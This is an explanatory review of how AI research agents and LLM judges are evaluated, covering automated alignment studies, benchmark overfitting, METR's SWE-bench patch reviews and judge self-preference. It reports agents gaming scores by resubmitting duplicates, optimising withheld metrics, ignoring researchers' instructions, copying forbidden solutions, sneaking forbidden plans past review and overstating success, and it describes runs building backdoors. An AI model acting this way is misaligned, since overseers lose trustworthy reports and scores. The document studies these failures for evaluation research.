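The two sides put in unequal effort, because the agents worked a combined 800 hours over five days. The agents could also submit as often as they liked. If someone tries hundreds of methods and keeps the one with the best test score, some of that score will be luck, and the method may exploit quirks of the test data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods and so can't give an unbiased final result.

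Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the agents' ideas on tasks the agents had not used to develop them. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. Wen and colleagues explain that it relies heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, which are much weaker on code.

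A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system produced a gain of half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method used as the agents' most effective, but according to the full report it had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. The researchers suspect that they drew out the larger model's own preferences poorly, and they tested only one way of doing so.

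### August 2026: benchmarks decide whether a fix worked

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, tested whether agents could correct known faults in small models. It used ten faults that benchmarks already measure, such as deception and sycophancy. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and submit the result for scoring.

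In April, the agents submitted predictions for a fixed set of test examples. In August, they submitted the trained model, and a separate program ran the benchmarks on it. The agents knew the names of the scored benchmarks but never saw the test questions.

For each benchmark b, the score is the share of the distance between the untrained model and a perfect result that the training covers:

closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (1 − baseline_b).

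Anthropic calls this measure "safety headroom closed". On one hallucination benchmark, for example, the untrained model scored 0.577, so a trained model that scored 0.79 would have closed about half the gap to a perfect score of 1.

Each fault had between three and five scored benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each one, which lowers the score when improvement is uneven. If a method closed 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third, the ordinary average would be 63 percent, but the geometric mean is 43 percent. If the score on any benchmark failed to improve, the overall score was zero.

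Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark for each fault entirely hidden from the agents. The table gives the best score on the visible benchmarks and describes the hidden one.

| Fault | Behaviour that counts against the model | Headroom closed (%) | What the withheld benchmark tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the user's goal | 96 | Choices between reward and ethics in text adventures |
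| Deception | Stating what it knows to be false, under pressure | 82 | A different incentive to deceive |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79 | The same attack on an agent that uses tools |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67 | An unfamiliar family of disguises |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 60 | Scenes with two people, in new occupations |
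| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | 57 | A regulation absent from the visible set |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41 | Games absent from the visible set |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the source does not support | 40 | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know | 39 | Science questions |
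| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26 | Pushback from the user over several turns |

Readers can't use these percentages to rank the faults by difficulty, because the target models and benchmarks differ from row to row. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten withheld benchmarks. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The final test was an audit with Petri, an open-source tool. An auditor model invents a scenario designed to provoke the fault and talks to the trained model for one, three or five turns. A judge then scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. Models trained with the agents' methods scored better than the untrained model for almost every combination of fault and conversation length. The audit is stronger evidence than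 the withheld benchmarks because it did not influence any choice, whereas Chen and colleagues had used those benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to audit.

The study also compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method outscored the best human proposal on all seven faults that the researchers worked on. However, the researchers couldn't see a score and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of 3 points, the highest score would overstate the method's true performance by about 8 points on average. The bias is smaller in practice because real methods differ in quality. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

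In Anthropic's chart for deception, the agents close 85 percent of the gap and people close 20 percent. The agents' figure is the average of their final results across several runs, and the human figure is the average of six separate proposals. The agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best of those six.

### What happens to the write-up

In both studies, two agents that submitted identical models would have received the same score, apart from noise, however persuasively each described its method. Zhou's experiment lacked this protection, and the judge there approved more and more wrong answers.

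Chen and colleagues still required each agent to write a short paper before training began, explaining its method and the reasons for it. The system froze this text before there were any results, so the agent couldn't rewrite its reasoning to suit the outcome. One automated monitor then checked the code for rule violations, such as training on benchmark data. Another compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper left out an essential detail.

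The reviewer, a language model, read the agent's explanation but treated it as a set of claims to check against the code. Its approval only allowed a method to proceed to scoring. Agents still had a reason to write persuasively, and in 8 of the 1,601 proposals the researchers confirmed an attempt to get a forbidden plan approved. None of those methods reached the top three on the leaderboard.

Two additional runs gave a judge's opinion of the proposal more influence by letting the agents train a method only if Claude Sonnet 5 rated it sufficiently surprising compared with the existing literature. The winning methods were rated more novel than the originals and matched or beat them on the scored benchmarks. In the Petri audit, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the original, but the one for sycophancy was less safe. With one run for each fault, this is weak evidence, but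 it gives no reason to think that a judge can predict from a proposal's novelty how well the method will generalise.

Some of the benchmarks used to measure results still rely on a language model to grade free-form answers, as Petri does. Those judges see what the trained model wrote but not the research agent's case for its method. They can still have other biases, such as a preference for a certain length or style, and an agent that optimises against them may end up training a model to exploit those biases.

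### What a high score can miss

A benchmark score is a proxy for the property researchers care about, and a method can raise the score without improving that property. In both studies, some agents gamed their scores this way. This can also happen without any intent to cheat, because an agent keeps whatever scores best.

Chen and colleagues gave one team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection. The winning method closed 70.9 percent of the headroom on that benchmark. It closed 2.0 percent on one of the two other prompt injection benchmarks in the visible set and −11.9 percent on the other, where it made the model worse.

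The experiment was repeated on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, and each team was scored on a different benchmark. The median agent's best method achieved between 24 and 79 percent of the possible improvement, depending on the benchmark. A team's winning method made almost no difference, on average, on the tests the team had not optimised for.

A model can also score well on a single jailbreak benchmark by refusing everything. To prevent this, the researchers rejected any method that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Without this check, the leaderboard would have favoured the rejected methods, which closed 95 percent of the headroom on one benchmark, compared with 43 percent for the accepted ones. One rejected model complied with only 6 percent of harmless requests, when the minimum was 58 percent.

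The usual check on general ability was less strict. It rejected a method only if the 95 percent confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the interval for the untrained model. The researchers calculate that a fall of less than roughly 11 to 13 points would usually pass. Scores on IFEval, a benchmark of instruction-following, fell for all ten reported methods, and by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. No fall was large enough for this test to detect, but the fact that every score fell suggests that the training did impair instruction-following. Anthropic's summary goes further than these results support when it says that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities".

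A high score on the visible benchmarks also did not guarantee an equally large improvement in the audit. The agents closed about the same share of the benchmark headroom on both faults, 79 percent for prompt injection and 82 percent for deception. In the audit, the winning method lowered the Petri score for prompt injection from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86 percent of the distance to the best possible score of 1. For deception, it lowered the score from 7.5 to 5.7, or about 28 percent of the distance.

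Most of the improvement in audit scores came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. On deception, a method near the median scored 5.4 in the audit, slightly better than the winner's 5.7, though the difference was well within the margin of error. The method at the bottom scored 8.1, which was worse than no training, even though it had improved the benchmark score. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two faults, so they can't say whether further progress on the benchmarks stops helping or helps too little to detect.

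In another experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. They closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 percent for the released version. The agents were optimising the Petri audit score, so the audit could no longer serve as an independent test.

### Runs in which the score was misleading

Three case studies of automated alignment runs, published in August 2026, show in more detail what agents do while a score rises. In a typical run, four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and made about 200 submissions, each scored on a withheld metric and posted to a leaderboard. The researchers also copied an agent's conversation partway through the run and asked the copy what it was working on. A judge then rated, from 0 to 100, how closely the agent's stated goal and actual behaviour matched what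 the researchers wanted.

The agents in one run had to teach a model to associate certain concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could supply a missing one. The score climbed steadily, and the researcher in charge thought at first that every agent had stayed focused and done valuable work. But the mid-run questions revealed that one agent had abandoned its own experiment to copy a competitor. Another had given up on the public metric and was optimising the withheld one directly. A third had decided that the withheld metric was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row, hoping for a lucky result. None of this did much harm to the run as a whole.

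The score failed in the opposite way when agents tried to install a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger) that would survive later training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, so the leaderboard no longer showed which methods were better. The agents then devised harder tests and used them to develop more durable backdoors. The researchers considered this by far the most successful of the three runs, and a repeat with one fewer agent went similarly. The researchers suspect that the agents pursued the purpose of the task because they could no longer raise their score. However, the agents described their work in increasingly obscure language, which made it hard for people to verify.

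In the remaining run, the score came from a language model rather than a measured outcome. The agents had to gather evidence for an assigned claim about the AI safety community and write a blog post arguing for it. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The agents had worked out that the judge's scores varied between readings, so they kept resubmitting the same text in the hope of a higher score. The researchers told them to do proper research instead, but the agents prioritised the original instruction to maximise the score.

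When the researchers repeated this task, the person in charge dismissed the whole run as worthless, but the mid-run questions showed that some agents had done real work. One agent restarted with no memory of the competition and began collecting data from an online forum, then went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place.

The agents' own explanations, which a score is meant to exclude, helped expose these problems. The researchers warn that an agent could lie when questioned, but a developer can check its answers against its submissions, since ten near-identical entries are visible whatever the agent says. A developer can therefore keep explanations out of the grade and still use them to decide which parts of the record to inspect. The researchers chose these runs as illustrations, so the runs don't indicate how often a rising score is misleading.

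### Judges that see results and records

Many research questions have no single score to optimise, so someone has to decide whether an experiment was valid and what its result means. Two later benchmarks use automated judges for this, and they differ mainly in what the judge can see.

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) tested whether models can tell which experiments are worth running. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed small follow-up experiments. For each experiment, the model had to register an event in advance, such as one method beating another by at least five percentage points. A separate model, the executor, then wrote the code and ran it.

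Kanke deleted the results the executor handed in and reran the executor's evaluation on a new machine. Kanke used the rerun to decide whether the registered event had occurred, so an executor could not simply report a result it never obtained. The rerun used the executor's own code, however, so it would reproduce any honest mistake in that code.

Three judges assessed each experiment from its registration, the executor's notes, the files the executor left behind and the output of the rerun. Two of the judges were also among the six models under test, so Kanke guarded against self-preference by not telling the judges which model had proposed or built the experiment. The judges could still read the executor's explanation in its notes, but they also saw results that the executor could not alter.

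The judges rated 194 of the 415 proposed experiments as sound, valuable and new. A second review, by the same three models, shows why a measured outcome alone would have been a poor grade. Four groups of agents had proposed nearly the same experiment, which tested whether a model's own errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. The reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis, but the event occurred only for the three groups that had set their threshold at five percentage points, and not for the fourth, which had set it at eight.

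The same problem affects comparisons between models. Registered events occurred in 25 percent of the sound experiments from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and in 52 percent of those from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The two GPT models usually required the edge of a confidence interval to pass the threshold, which is harder than requiring only the estimate to pass, so the gap does not show that the Claude models proposed better experiments. A benchmark that counted successes would have penalised the GPT models for being careful. When the event did not occur in a sound experiment, the reviewers still found the evidence informative half the time.

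In *ResearchFlow-Eval*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) graded whole projects instead of single experiments. They broke a published paper on decoding movement from brain recordings into ten claims that a research system had to establish, each with its own success criterion. The systems worked through seven stages, from a literature review to a finished paper, without seeing the published paper.

The judge graded each stage separately. It received the rubric, the relevant parts of the original paper, the system's submission for that stage and the earlier work the stage depended on. The submission for the experimental stage was code, logs and results. The judge had to cite evidence for each rating, and it rated anything that depended on fabricated experiments or leaked answers zero. For each of the ten claims, it also decided whether the evidence met the criterion, regardless of what the system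 had said about its own success.

In the first set of runs, the nine systems reported success on as many as eight claims, but the judge found that no system had met the criteria for more than four. A judge relying on the systems' reports would therefore have given some of them far too much credit. The two counts are maximums and may come from different systems, so they don't show that half of all reported successes were false.

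Jiang and colleagues had a second judge from another developer score every run, and on average both the experimental work and its results scored lower than the planning. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, averaged 83.6 out of 100 for the design of its method and 46.2 for the quality of its results. The two scores use different rubrics, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. The benchmark is also based on a single research project.

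Comparing scores from these two benchmarks can't isolate the effect of the judges' inputs, because the tasks, models and rubrics also differ. Rerunning rTaste's judges on the same experiments without the executor's notes would be a more direct test.

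## What tests and final answers leave out

Grading an agent only on its results keeps its explanation from influencing the judge, but it can also hide information the judge needs. A final answer may not show how the agent reached it, though a trace can. A test covers only the requirements written into it, though project documents can supply missing ones. Finished code may not show why the agent chose one behaviour over another, and that reason is harder to recover without the agent's explanation.

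### A page the agent never opened

*GroundEval*, by the independent researcher Jeffrey Flynt, tests whether agents use the right evidence when they answer questions about a company's records. In the case that the two judges scored so highly, the question was whether anyone had created a page on the company's wiki involving an employee named Jamie on 2 March 2026. The agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered that no such page existed. It did exist, and the trace shows that the agent never opened it.

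The judges, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, received only the question and the agent's written response, so they could not check the agent's explanation of its search against a trace. Kimi-K2.6 gave the agent credit for checking all the wiki activity on that date, which the agent had not done.

Flynt's method uses no language model as a judge. It compares the agent's final answer with the true state of the records to get an answer score. It then compares the trace with a contract, which lists what the agent had to check and what it was allowed to see, to get a trajectory score. If v is the rate at which the agent's tool calls broke rules about access or time, the combined score is

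S = (w_a × S_answer + w_t × S_trajectory) × (1 − v)².

For questions about whether something is absent, the answer score has a weight (w_a) of 0.3 and the trajectory score has a weight (w_t) of 0.7. The agent had an answer score of 0.000, a trajectory score of 0.273 and no violations, so its combined score was 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191.

The paper's abstract attributes a score of 0.000 to the missing retrieval, but that is the score for the agent's answer. The agent said "no" when the correct answer was "yes", so grading against an answer key would have given the same zero without any trace. The 0.273 came from grading the trace. Flynt also reports that the agent covered none of the required search space, but does not explain where the remaining credit came from.

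The judges lacked both the trace and a reference answer, so the case can't show which would have corrected them. Flynt's main concern is a different failure, a correct answer based on evidence the agent should not have used, such as a document written after the date in the question, but the final answer was wrong in all three of the paper's worked examples. In one of them, the agent opened meeting transcripts that an employee's role barred her from seeing and concluded that she could have known what they contained. The trace recorded seven violations, but the reported combined score of 0.230 is 0.6 × 0.384, which leaves out the penalty for violations.

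The wider benchmark has 96 questions about a simulated company with 72 people and 22,530 recorded events. Flynt ran the same agent with and without access to the records.

| What the question asks | Questions | Answer score without records | Answer score with records | Trajectory score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a person could have known at a given time | 30 | 0.200 | 0.214 | 0.637 |
| Whether one event led to another | 27 | 0.220 | 0.063 | 0.357 |
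| Whether something happened at all | 39 | 0.487 | 0.359 | 0.421 |

Access to the records barely helped on one group of questions and lowered the answer score on the other two. The agent may have searched badly, or the scoring may be too strict. On the causal questions, for instance, the score also depends on whether the agent named the right event identifiers and an approved mechanism.

Flynt did not have the judges score these 96 responses and does not report how many correct answers rested on invalid evidence, so the claim that such failures are "common rather than exceptional" has little support. Flynt also built the simulator, designed the scoring and chose the example. This one case shows that a fluent account of a search can convince two capable judges, but not how often this happens.

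Changing the evidence is another way to find out whether an answer depends on it. *EviScope* (Deswal, 2026) kept each of 40 questions fixed while removing its evidence, adding distractions or inserting a contradiction. Although Gemini 3.5 Flash did well overall, it answered 5 percent of the questions with contradictory evidence, when it should have declined. These were only a few cases, but a benchmark that counted correct answers to the original questions would have missed all of them.

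A trace is more direct, but it also has gaps. If a developer puts a document into the agent's prompt in advance, the trace won't include a retrieval. The judge also needs to know what the agent should have opened. Flynt's system drafts the contract from an observed run, so if that run didn't use a relevant database, a human reviewer has to notice the omission and add the database.

### Patches that pass the tests

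Software gives better evidence of what a measured outcome can leave out, because experts have reviewed code that had already passed its tests. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, a model is given the codebase from before the fix and a description of the issue, and it writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The benchmark then runs two sets of tests. The first set should fail on the old code and pass on the new code, and the second checks that the patch hasn't broken anything that used to work.

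METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, compared test results with a fuller review in its *Research Update* (2025), using 18 issues from two large projects. Its agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the original developers' tests in 38 percent of attempts. METR staff reviewed 15 of the patches and judged that none was ready to merge into the projects' official code.

Four of those 15 patches passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one had a fault in its core functionality that the tests missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the original developers took to complete an issue.

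The reviewers accepted none of the four patches, but with so small a sample the true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 50 percent. They also knew that an agent had written the patches, and they did not grade any human-written patches for comparison.

The traces showed that several agents had found the human developer's solution on GitHub, although they were instructed not to look at any later code. The tests could not detect this, because copied code passes them just as original code does. METR could identify these runs only from the record of what the agent opened, and did not need the agent's explanation. It excluded them.

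### What project maintainers accepted

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) fixed several of these weaknesses. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project. Four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

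The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. METR did not tell them who had written each patch. They accepted only 68 percent of the human patches. METR treats this as a measure of how much maintainers' decisions vary, and divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34 percent acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50 percent.

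On average, the share of patches that passed the tests was 34.9 points higher than the share the maintainers accepted, or 24.2 points higher after the adjustment. These two gaps imply the underlying rates. If T is the share that passed the tests and M the share that the maintainers accepted, then

T − M = 34.9 and T − M/0.68 = 24.2,

which gives an M of about 23 percent and a T of about 58 percent. The maintainers therefore accepted roughly 39 percent of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68 percent of the human patches. METR's own summary is that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing patches, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

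The calculation assumes that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue for which the tests had wrongly rejected a patch. However, METR did not choose these patches at random, and the tests do reject valid solutions to other issues. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an issue whose tests fail many valid solutions because they require a particular function name that isn't needed to solve the problem.

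The artificial review conditions could have raised or lowered the acceptance rate. METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed automated tests, which may have made them more lenient, and asked them to ignore missing tests. But the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks, which may have made them stricter. METR acknowledges that the blinding was imperfect, since a maintainer could remember a human patch or recognise an AI model's style.

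The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed pytest, so the larger gap there could reflect either the project or the reviewer. The agents had a single attempt at each issue, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR therefore does not conclude that the models cannot write acceptable patches, and suspects that better prompting would fix many of the problems.

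### What a judge would need to reject them

The maintainers attributed each rejection mainly to a fault in the core functionality, damage to other code, or poor code quality. METR's earlier review also counted missing tests and documentation. A judge could find some of these problems by reading the patch, but finding others requires knowledge of the project.

| Reason for rejection | What the patch can show | What else the judge may need |
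|---|---|---|
| Fault in core functionality | Errors in the logic | The intended behaviour, if the issue is vague |
| Damage to other code | Changes to shared or unrelated files | The rest of the codebase and a way to run it |
| Poor code quality | Repetition and needless length | The project's conventions and existing functions |
| Missing tests or documentation | That the patch contains none | The project's standards for both |

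One of METR's examples from 2025 is a function that slices a string without cutting an emoji in half. The agent's version worked as well as the human's, but it was longer, repeated some checks unnecessarily and did not use the project's existing function for counting characters. A judge that saw only the patch could penalize its length, but it would have to search the codebase to find the existing function.

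In another example, the agent had to make a Python testing library accept type aliases (alternative names for data types). Its code handled ordinary aliases but ignored any custom rule that a user had registered for one. The tests caught this mistake. A judge that saw only the patch and the original request would very likely have missed it, because the request doesn't mention custom rules. However, a comment on the issue linked to code for a similar feature and recommended handling aliases similarly. A judge that followed the link would have had a better idea of what to look for.

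All of the material in the last column can come from sources other than the agent. A developer can give the judge the codebase, the issue's discussion and the project's written standards, which all existed before the agent started work. But maintainers may know things that aren't written down anywhere, and METR's study does not measure how much of their knowledge a judge could recover from documents.

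### Choices the code does not explain

In a third example from METR, the agent had to write a function that applies an operation to each element of an array. Its version skipped empty positions and returned the array, while the human version visited the empty positions and returned nothing. The issue did not specify these behaviours, the tests did not cover them, and METR's reviewer could not tell which version was right.

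A trace might show which files the agent read before writing the function, but not necessarily why the agent skipped the empty positions. The agent explained in a code comment that this is standard behaviour in JavaScript, and the reviewer thought so too. The comment helps because it explains the difference with a claim that a judge can check.

*GroundEval* cites research showing that a model's written reasoning is not always a faithful account of how it reached an answer, and avoids this problem by examining only what the agent did. That is sensible for checking whether an agent opened a document. But to decide whether a design choice is acceptable, the judge mainly needs to know whether a good reason for it exists, which it can check whether or not that reason guided the agent.

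Even when the reason is correct, the project's maintainers might prefer to depart from the JavaScript standard, so the judge would also need to know their view. To reduce the risk of persuasion, a developer could hide the explanation at first, then ask the generator for a short reason for one specific choice.

### Reference answers and guidelines

A judge can often get missing context from a source other than the generator. In *Graders Should Cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) gave judges "privileged information", which helps with grading and which the generators never see. It included reference answers, grading guidelines and descriptions of images.

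Their most detailed test used Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images. For each question, a judge compared one response from Gemini 1.5 Pro with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The judge graded each pair eight times, alternating the order of the responses to reduce position bias. About five people also rated each pair on a scale from −3 to 3, and the team averaged their ratings.

The table gives the Spearman correlation between the judge's ratings and the average human ratings. This measures how similarly the two rank the pairs, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no relationship.

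| Context given to the judge | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.275 |
| Guidelines | 0.283 | 0.317 |
| Image description | 0.323 | 0.346 |
| Reference answer | 0.492 | 0.571 |
| Reference answer and guidelines | 0.571 | 0.628 |
| All three | 0.578 | 0.638 |

With all three kinds of context, both judges did slightly better than an individual human rater, who reached 0.55. The reference answer accounts for most of the gain. Guidelines alone barely helped Gemini 1.5 Flash, but they helped both judges when combined with a reference answer.

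Part of the improvement may come from showing the judges the same reference answers that the human raters saw. If a reference answer was wrong, both could make the same mistake and still agree. The guidelines raise another concern. According to one passage in the paper, they were written to emphasise correctness over length, but according to another, a model wrote them from the human ratings for each question. If so, they could have given the judge hints about the ratings it had to match. The 0.571 result for Gemini 1.5 Pro avoids this second problem because the judge was given only the reference answer.

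The judges also improved on olympiad mathematics. Zhou and colleagues measured how well five judges agreed with experts who had compared 136 pairs of solutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, and its correlation with the experts rose from about 0.34 to 0.71 when it saw a worked reference solution. A simple program that checked only the final answers reached 0.60, so knowing the correct answer could explain much of the improvement. The rest may come from giving credit for partly correct work.

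On RewardBench, which contains 2,985 pairs of responses with a known preference, guidelines raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 88.1 to 94.4 percent. A model wrote many of the guidelines from 20 rated examples in each category, and the judge then graded the whole category, apparently including those examples. This may have inflated the gain a little.

Trusted context did not clearly remove self-preference. Of Gemini 1.5 Pro's grading errors on Vibe-Eval, 43.3 percent were consistent with favouring its own responses without trusted context, and 45.5 percent with it. These are shares of the errors in each condition, so the number of such errors could still have fallen. The percentages would fit 13 of 30 errors without the context and 5 of 11 with it, which are too few for a firm conclusion.

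The main limitation of Zhou and colleagues' study for information restriction is that it added trusted context but still showed judges the complete responses, including any explanation from the generator. A developer could test whether a reference answer can replace that explanation by grading the same outputs under four conditions, with the explanation shown or hidden and the reference answer supplied or omitted. The test would also show whether a reference answer protects a judge from a misleading explanation. A reference answer might also prevent some of the false rejections that strong judges made after reading the reasoning, since they could check doubtful passages against it.

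Reference answers are also expensive for hard problems, and open-ended work has no single correct answer. Developers can instead write down what experts look for. According to a summary by the software vendor Hyrax (2026), the AI company Cognition did this for a coding benchmark called FrontierCode. More than 20 maintainers from 36 projects turned their standards into grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. Claude Opus 4.8, which is newer than any model in METR's study, met the standard on only 13.4 percent of the hardest tasks. The tasks differ from METR's, so the two results do not show whether models have improved.

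Trusted context can also mislead a judge if the judge treats every feature of a reference solution as a requirement. In METR's array example, a judge told to match the human version would reject the agent's function for returning the array, although the issue didn't rule that out. SWE-bench's tests have the same flaw when they require an arbitrary function name. A reference solution is safer when the developer marks which of its features the task requires.

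## Hiding who produced the output

Reference answers did not clearly stop Gemini 1.5 Pro from favouring its own responses, so a developer worried about self-preference may also want to hide which model wrote each response. Benchmarks often do this by deleting model names, as Kanke did in *rTaste*.

A judge can identify who wrote an output from a label, such as a model's name, a filename or the phrase "your earlier answer", or from stylistic habits in vocabulary, sentence structure and formatting. Labels are easy to delete, but the style remains because it is part of the output the judge has to read.

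### Labels that name an author

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), three commercial models judged blog posts with no author label, a true label or a false label. The label "Claude" raised scores regardless of who wrote the post, and "Gemini" lowered them. False labels shifted preferences by up to 50 percentage points, enough to reverse a ranking. This is strong evidence that names affect scores, but weaker evidence of self-preference. When Claude gives a high score to a post labelled "Claude", it may be favouring itself or responding to the name's reputation, as the other judges apparently did.

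Some labels have little or no effect. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewed research manuscripts with hidden, high-prestige or low-prestige authors. Qwen2.5-VL's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38, and Pixtral-Large's varied just as little. Prestige didn't change how often the models found errors either. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found a small, persistent preference for texts whose filenames suggested a human author rather than a language model. The filename often had a larger effect that depended on the text and the judge.

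### Recognising a model by its style

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models with a stronger preference for their own text were also better at recognising it, and proposed that recognition helps cause the preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found a similar link by asking judges which outputs were their own. On a coding benchmark, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 (1 would mean no self-preference) for the outputs that judges recognised as their own.

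They also tested a rival explanation, that judges simply favor familiar text. A standard measure of familiarity is perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict the text. Among the outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48 on the coding benchmark but only 1.03 on a medical one.

A correlation between recognition and preference has another possible cause. According to *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026), models tend to label text as their own when they rate it as better. A judge that rates an answer highly might therefore both prefer it and label it as its own, without recognising the text. To separate these explanations, an experiment has to vary the judge's information about the author while keeping the answer's quality fixed.

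### Choices without a writing style

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea removed prose style as a clue to authorship by having models judge selections instead of prose. They gave ten models a pool of 200 one-sentence constraints on a story's events, characters, setting and style. Each model chose the 20 it considered most useful for a single story, and did so 30 times, for a total of 300 sets. No model wrote a story, and the wording of the constraints was fixed, so a set could not reveal any model's prose style.

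It could still reveal a model's taste. A simple classifier traced 50.7 percent of the sets to the right model, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing.

The same ten models then judged every set three times without labels. They scored each set from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, tellability (whether the story would have a point worth telling) and dimensionality (whether the constraints give one another meaning). Seven of the ten gave their own sets a higher average score than other models' sets. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every judge gave its sets high scores, so it may simply have chosen well.

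To allow for this, Chae and colleagues fitted the model

score = β₀ + β_S × self + judge + selector + set,

where "self" is 1 if the judge is grading its own set and 0 otherwise. The other terms account for how strict each judge is, how good each selector's sets are overall, and the repeated scoring of the same set. β_S is what remains, the number of points a judge adds because the set is its own.

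With all ten judges, the estimate of self-preference, β_S, was 0.181 (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.23). It fell to 0.003 (−0.05 to 0.06) without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which each gave one of two adjacent scores at least 81 percent of the time. This drop is surprising because neither judge scored its own sets much differently from the rest. One possible reason is that other judges thought these two judges' sets were weak. The statistical model would then predict that both would give their own sets lower scores, and would treat the absence of lower scores as self-preference.

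Excluding two judges after seeing their scores is questionable, so Chae and colleagues also analysed all ten and let the effect differ from judge to judge. The estimate was again 0.18, but the interval now ran from −0.08 to 0.44, and the effect had a standard deviation of 0.41 across judges. The judges therefore showed no reliable self-preference as a group, but individual judges may still have favoured their own sets or marked them down.

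It is also unclear why self-preference disappeared. Chae and colleagues suspect that the judges could not recognise their own taste in a list of constraints, which would fit the idea that self-preference depends on recognition. But they also controlled for quality more carefully than most earlier studies did, so the effect in those studies may have been partly measurement error.

### True and false labels

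The second experiment added labels. For each judge, Chae and colleagues formed 40 pairs of sets, one by the judge itself and one by another model, that the judge had scored almost identically without labels. The judge then scored each set separately, with a prompt that described it as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Each description was true half the time. The prompt never named a model, so reputation could not explain the result.

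Sets labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average than sets labelled as another model's. The effect was 0.57 points for dimensionality, 0.53 for originality, 0.32 for tellability and 0.29 for coherence. The true source changed scores by only 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. Judges gave sets labelled as their own an average of 4.92 when the label was true and 4.91 when it was false.

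The table compares each judge's labelled scores with its blind scores. The first column of numbers shows the gap from the blind experiment before any adjustment for quality.

| Judge | Blind: own sets minus others' | Change when labelled as its own | Change when labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.10 |
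| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.24 | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
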